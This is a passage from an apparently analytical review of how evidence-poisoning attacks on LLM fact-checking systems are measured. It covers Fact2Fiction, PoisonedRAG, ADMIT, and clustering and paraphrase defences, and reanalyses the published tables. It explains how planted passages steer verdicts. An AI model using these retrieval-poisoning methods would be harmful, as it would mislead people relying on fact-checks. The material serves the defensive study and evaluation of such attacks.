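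An evaluator should therefore report the contamination share for each sub-question and how many sub-questions retrieved any planted text. To do this, the evaluator must record the searches made during the attack, because an agent may ask different questions after reading planted text.

The attack can also affect the number of searches. DEFAME searches again when its verdict is "not enough information" (NEI). If planted text settles the verdict in the first round, DEFAME would not run those further searches, which might have found more genuine passages. A high contamination share could therefore be partly a result of the attack's success as well as a cause of it.

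Contamination shares are hard to compare between systems. Planting eight passages per claim gave a contamination share of 64.8 per cent on DEFAME and 25.4 per cent on InFact, yet the attack inverted slightly more of InFact's verdicts. InFact probably reads more passages per claim, so the planted ones make up less of the total. Doubling the number of planted passages raised InFact's contamination share to 46.4 per cent.

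### Similar retrieval, different verdicts

He and colleagues used AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. For each system, they kept only the supported and refuted claims that it had judged correctly before the attack, which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. In the main tests, both systems and the attacks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. For N claims, the two measures of damage are:

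Attack success rate (ASR) = verdicts inverted from SUP to REF or from REF to SUP ÷ N

System fail rate (SFR) = claims that receive any wrong verdict ÷ N

The third measure, the successful injection rate (SIR), is the contamination share. The difference between SFR and ASR is the share of claims that ended in a neutral verdict, either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Dividing by SFR gives the share of failures that were neutral:

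Neutral share = (SFR − ASR) ÷ SFR

Every claim started with a correct SUP or REF verdict, so every changed verdict is a failure. The neutral share therefore equals →NEI, provided →NEI counts both neutral labels.

The table gives results for DEFAME when the attacker planted one passage for every 100 clean ones. All values are percentages, and the neutral share is calculated from the published figures.

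| Planted text | SIR | ASR | SFR | Neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself, or a denial of it | 49.9 | 17.8 | 34.9 | 49 |
| Instructions to give a certain verdict | 42.9 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 51 |
| False evidence about the claim | 48.1 | 24.5 | 36.1 | 32 |
| False evidence with the claim attached (PoisonedRAG) | 65.6 | 33.5 | 47.6 | 30 |
| False evidence for each sub-question (Fact2Fiction) | 64.8 | 42.4 | 55.8 | 24 |

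PoisonedRAG and Fact2Fiction had almost the same contamination share, but the share of verdicts inverted was 8.9 percentage points higher for Fact2Fiction. He et al. conclude that the content of planted evidence matters as well as whether the system retrieves it. On InFact, the contamination shares were also close, at 24.7 per cent for PoisonedRAG and 25.4 per cent for Fact2Fiction, while the attack success rates were 35.8 and 46.0 per cent.

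The first and third rows show why the split is useful. Repeating or denying the claim scored about the same as false evidence on both SIR and SFR, so the attacks look equally harmful by those measures. But about half of the failures from repetition were neutral, compared with a third of those from false evidence. DEFAME seems to have treated mere repetition of the claim as a reason for doubt more often than as proof.

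More planted text did not always produce many more inversions. Raising Fact2Fiction's budget from 2 to 8 per cent on InFact increased the contamination share from 46.4 to 82.7 per cent, but increased ASR only from 54.5 to 59.9 per cent. On DEFAME, raising the budget from 1 to 8 per cent lowered the neutral share from 24 to 15 per cent, apparently because planted text crowded out genuine text, leaving less reason to withhold a verdict.

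The neutral share combines "not enough evidence" with "conflicting evidence", and the published figures do not show how many verdicts received each label.

### A defence that trades inversions for neutral verdicts

He and colleagues also tested a defence that tries to detect planted passages. After each search, it sorts the results into two groups by similarity and discards a tightly clustered group, because passages planted for the same claim tend to resemble one another. Against PoisonedRAG on DEFAME, the defence lowered ASR from 33.5 to 10.0 per cent. SFR fell much less, from 47.6 to 35.3 per cent.

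The table shows the published percentages as numbers of claims, for attacks with a 1 per cent budget. In each pair, the first figure is without the defence and the second is with it.

| System and attack | Inverted verdicts | Neutral verdicts | All failures | Neutral share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 90 / 27 | 38 / 68 | 128 / 95 | 30 / 72 |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 114 / 70 | 36 / 57 | 150 / 127 | 24 / 45 |
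| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 98 / 38 | 49 / 43 | 147 / 81 | 33 / 53 |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 126 / 73 | 53 / 57 | 179 / 130 | 30 / 44 |

In the first row, the defence removed 63 of the 90 inversions, a reduction of 70 per cent. But neutral verdicts rose by 30, so DEFAME gave the right verdict on only 33 more claims, and total failures fell by 26 per cent. ASR alone would overstate the improvement, because the new neutral verdicts offset nearly half of the reduction in inversions. The value of the defence depends on how bad a neutral verdict is for the user.

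ASR can also be a poor guide to where a defence works best. Against PoisonedRAG, the defence lowered ASR by 23.5 points on DEFAME and 21.9 on InFact, which makes it look slightly better on DEFAME. But it lowered SFR by 12.3 points on DEFAME and 24.0 on InFact, so it restored about twice as many correct verdicts on InFact.

For InFact, the neutral share rose from 33 to 53 per cent even though the number of neutral verdicts fell from 49 to 43, because inversions fell faster. A rising neutral share therefore doesn't prove that a defence is producing more neutral verdicts, so an evaluator also needs the counts.

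Another defence has the system check a paraphrase of the claim instead of the wording the attacker prepared for. On DEFAME, this lowered Fact2Fiction's ASR from 42.4 to 39.4 per cent, while SFR rose slightly, from 55.8 to 56.1 per cent. The apparent improvement came entirely from neutral verdicts replacing inverted ones.

### Failures that the defence causes

The extra neutral verdicts on DEFAME could come from planted text that the filter missed or from genuine text that it discarded. After filtering, only 13.4 per cent of the passages were planted, which makes the second explanation plausible. Running the defended system on clean evidence would test this directly, but He and colleagues report results for the defences only under attack.

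Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, recommend answering each question with clean and with poisoned evidence, each with and without the defence. They tested question-answering systems, mainly with Llama-3-8B, an older and fairly small model. One defence was an adapted version of TrustRAG, from which He and colleagues took their clustering filter.

With one planted passage per question, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses and introduced it into 20 others. The number of responses with the attacker's answer therefore stayed at 60. Counting only prevented attacks would have suggested that TrustRAG worked, while comparing totals would have suggested that it had no effect.

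Both descriptions were wrong because Dahal and Xiong had counted any response that contained the attacker's answer, even one that mentioned it only to reject it. When they read the 40 changed pairs, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only six of the 20 introductions, so the defence had helped more than the totals indicated. Fact-checkers that return a fixed label largely avoid this problem, but it can affect studies that extract a verdict from free text.

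TrustRAG also appears to have made answers less definite when there was no attack. On 200 questions with clean evidence, an automatic judge could not determine whether 147 answers were correct with TrustRAG, compared with 80 without the defence. This resembles a shift towards neutral verdicts, although the judge's own uncertainty may account for some of the increase.

Some defences abstain whenever they suspect planted text, so every attack they catch becomes a non-answer. Dahal and Xiong found that one such detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used a single planted passage. Abstaining in those cases would cut ASR almost to zero but give the user no additional correct answers. With five planted passages, which could fill every place among the retrieved passages, the detector caught none of 96 successful attacks.

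### Would the verdicts have changed anyway?

He and colleagues set the temperature of the language models to 1.0 and do not report a rerun without an attack, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed without one. Because they kept only claims with a correct first verdict, random variation could only add failures.

The weakest attacks give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. In the main comparison, the lowest SFR was 34.9 per cent on DEFAME and 24.8 per cent on InFact. Some of those failures may be ordinary variation between runs. For example, if a rerun alone had changed 15 per cent of DEFAME's verdicts, the weakest attack would have added about 20 of the 35 points.

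Differences between attacks on the same system are more reliable, because ordinary variation should affect both attacks about equally. Using repeated trials and a statistical test, He and colleagues found that Fact2Fiction's lead over PoisonedRAG on DEFAME was unlikely to be chance. But their paper gives two sets of results for what appears to be the same PoisonedRAG test. In the main comparison, the SIR is 65.6 per cent, the ASR 33.5 per cent and the SFR 47.6 per cent. In a later comparison of models for writing the planted text, the same measures are 58.4, 25.2 and 38.9 per cent.

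The paper does not explain the difference. With the second set, Fact2Fiction's lead in ASR would be 17.2 points instead of 8.9, but its contamination share would also be 6.4 points higher, so the attacks would no longer be similar in retrieval. The InFact results would then be the better evidence that similar retrieval can lead to different verdicts.

Comparing systems is also difficult because each has its own set of claims. About 425 of the 500 development claims are supported or refuted, so DEFAME's 269 claims and InFact's 274 could have as few as 118 in common. A system that gets only easy claims right before the attack may look robust because those claims are also hard to attack. The mix of supported and refuted claims may differ too, and the published results pool both labels.

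Changing the language model inside DEFAME also changed the set of claims tested, to 263 for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 294 for DeepSeek-V3. At the 1 per cent budget, Fact2Fiction had similar SIRs (54.3 and 55.7 per cent) and ASRs (24.4 and 25.5 per cent) on the two models. SFR was 41.2 per cent with Gemini and 30.6 per cent with DeepSeek, giving neutral shares of 41 and 17 per cent. Gemini may be more likely to withhold a verdict, or its claims may have had less decisive evidence. Testing both models on the claims that both first judged correctly would help separate these explanations.

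The same caution applies to the finding that splitting claims protects a system. At the 8 per cent budget, PoisonedRAG inverted 57.4 per cent of verdicts on a simple system that searched only for the claim itself, 42.4 per cent on DEFAME and 45.3 per cent on InFact. He and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the sub-questions, which seems reasonable, but the simple system was tested on a third set of claims, 265 in all. Most of the apparent protection disappeared under Fact2Fiction, which plants text that addresses the sub-questions. It inverted 65.7 per cent of the simple system's verdicts, 63.6 per cent of DEFAME's and 59.9 per cent of InFact's.

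### ADMIT and the missing neutral verdicts

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested another planting attack on 11 language models and four datasets, including FEVER. Most of their tests used a single search followed by a single verdict. They took 100 claims per dataset, half with an initial verdict of SUP and half with REF, and set the main verifier's temperature to zero. Their ASR counts only inversions, as in the Fact2Fiction study, and they also report attack recall.

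Wu and colleagues chose their claims differently, by the system's verdict before the attack, whether or not it was correct. Inverting a verdict could therefore correct a mistake, so this ASR measures the attacker's control over the verdict and not strictly errors. When they included only FEVER claims where the model's own knowledge, its verdict with evidence and the correct label all agreed, ASR was 52 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the ordinary sample.

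The paper's headline result is an average ASR of 86 per cent. This appears to come from tests in which five passages were planted and the verifier read only five, so it saw hardly any genuine evidence. When the verifier read ten passages and five were planted, ASR was about 80 per cent for open-source models, 67 for models trained to reason at length and 65 for commercial ones. A single planted passage among five inverted GPT-4o's verdicts on an average of 37 per cent of claims across the four datasets.

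For FEVER, Wu and colleagues also reported the number of verdicts that changed to NEI. The ASR values match their main results for GPT-4o reading five passages. The table combines these figures and adds the contamination share, calculated as attack recall × passages planted ÷ 5. Because there are 100 claims, the last two columns can be read as either counts or percentages.

| Passages planted | Attack recall (%) | Contamination share (%) | Inverted | Changed to NEI |
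|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 43 | 4 |
| 2 | 99 | 40 | 54 | 6 |
| 3 | 99 | 59 | 59 | 5 |
| 4 | 98 | 78 | 63 | 7 |
| 5 | 96 | 96 | 81 | 10 |

Attack recall fell slightly while the number of inversions almost doubled, so recall did not reflect the damage. The largest jump came with the fifth passage, when the last genuine one usually disappeared. ASR rises unevenly whether or not neutral (NEI) verdicts are included, with successive gains of 13, 4, 6 and 21 points with them and 11, 5, 4 and 18 without. These figures, from Wu and colleagues, do not support their suggestion that the rise is uneven because ASR leaves out neutral verdicts, and that including them makes it more linear.

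The neutral share was between 8 and 11 per cent throughout, lower than the 24 per cent for Fact2Fiction on DEFAME at the smallest budget in the main comparison. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since FEVER has no "conflicting evidence" verdict. The counts are also small, and the 95 per cent interval for 4 neutral verdicts out of 47 changes is about 3 to 20 per cent.

Leaving neutral verdicts out of ASR is defensible when the attacker wants an inversion. *ToxicRAG* (2026), a study of poisoned question answering, also counts a refusal to answer as a failed attack. The omission is more of a problem when the same ASR is used to judge defences, as in the ADMIT study. One defence in that study grouped the retrieved passages with the model's own knowledge and chose the answer with the highest confidence. It lowered ASR on FEVER from 63 to 33 per cent, but the paper does not show how many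 of the prevented inversions became correct verdicts and how many became NEI.

A second defence judged each passage separately and took a majority vote, which raised ASR to 93 per cent. Many genuine passages probably did not settle the claim on their own and so could not outvote the planted passages that did. This defence would clearly have failed under any measure, and ASR was enough to show it.

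Wu and colleagues also attacked agents that search, read the results and decide whether to search again. As the number of planted passages per claim rose from one to five, ASR rose from 51 to 92 per cent on FEVER and from 37 to 88 per cent on HealthVer, a dataset of health claims. Attack recall was at least 99 per cent in every test. They observed that the agents tended to give a definite answer even when the evidence conflicted. The results with five passages are consistent with this, since at most 8 per cent of verdicts on FEVER could have been neutral. With one passage on HealthVer, 63 per cent of verdicts were not inverted, but the paper does not report how many of those became neutral.

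Language models also explain their verdicts, which gives evaluators another way to check attacks counted as successful. Wu and colleagues report that the explanation supported the inverted verdict in every successful attack, but one of their own examples casts doubt on this. The claim was that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic. After reading a planted passage about Alabama, o1-mini answered REF (refuted), but its explanation supported the claim, saying that only Florida borders both.

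### Tests on newer models

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. *GPE* includes two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and runs each with several methods of checking a claim. "Direct" makes one judgement from all the evidence. SAFE splits the text into separate facts and checks each one. STEEL assesses the evidence in stages and can normally search again. RAFTS writes arguments for and against the claim before judging it.

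Each method received the same three documents per claim, so the test measures how the methods weigh evidence, not how they search for it. The table gives GPT-5.4's percentage accuracy on 638 claims as the attacker replaced unaltered documents with real ones whose key facts had been changed.

| Method | No documents replaced | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
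| SAFE | 49.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| STEEL | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |
| RAFTS | 51.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |

Splitting the claim gave no protection here. SAFE, which splits it, lost 32.4 points when one document was altered, while the single judgement lost 11.5. The ranking of the two methods could differ in a system that searches for each fact, because the extra searches might find genuine evidence. *GPE* ran each configuration only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

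Accuracy on this test is also strict, since a system must choose the correct label from six options, five running from "false" through "mostly false" to "true", plus "uncertain". A second score gives partial credit: 0.75 for a label one step away, 0.5 for two steps and 0.25 for three. A complete reversal or a wrong "uncertain" scores zero.

The two scores together put an upper limit on how many verdicts RAFTS could have reversed. With one altered document, its accuracy was 9.2 per cent and its partial-credit score was 61.4. The remaining 52.2 points must have come from near misses worth at most 0.75 each, so at least 69.6 per cent of the claims were near misses. Complete reversals and wrong "uncertain" verdicts together made up at most about 21 per cent. The fall in accuracy from 51.7 to 9.2 per cent therefore came mostly from smaller shifts along the scale.

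The partial-credit score cannot distinguish between the kinds of answer in that last 21 per cent. A verifier gets zero whether it answers "uncertain" when its documents disagree or calls a false claim true, so a defence that replaced every complete reversal with "uncertain" would not improve either score.
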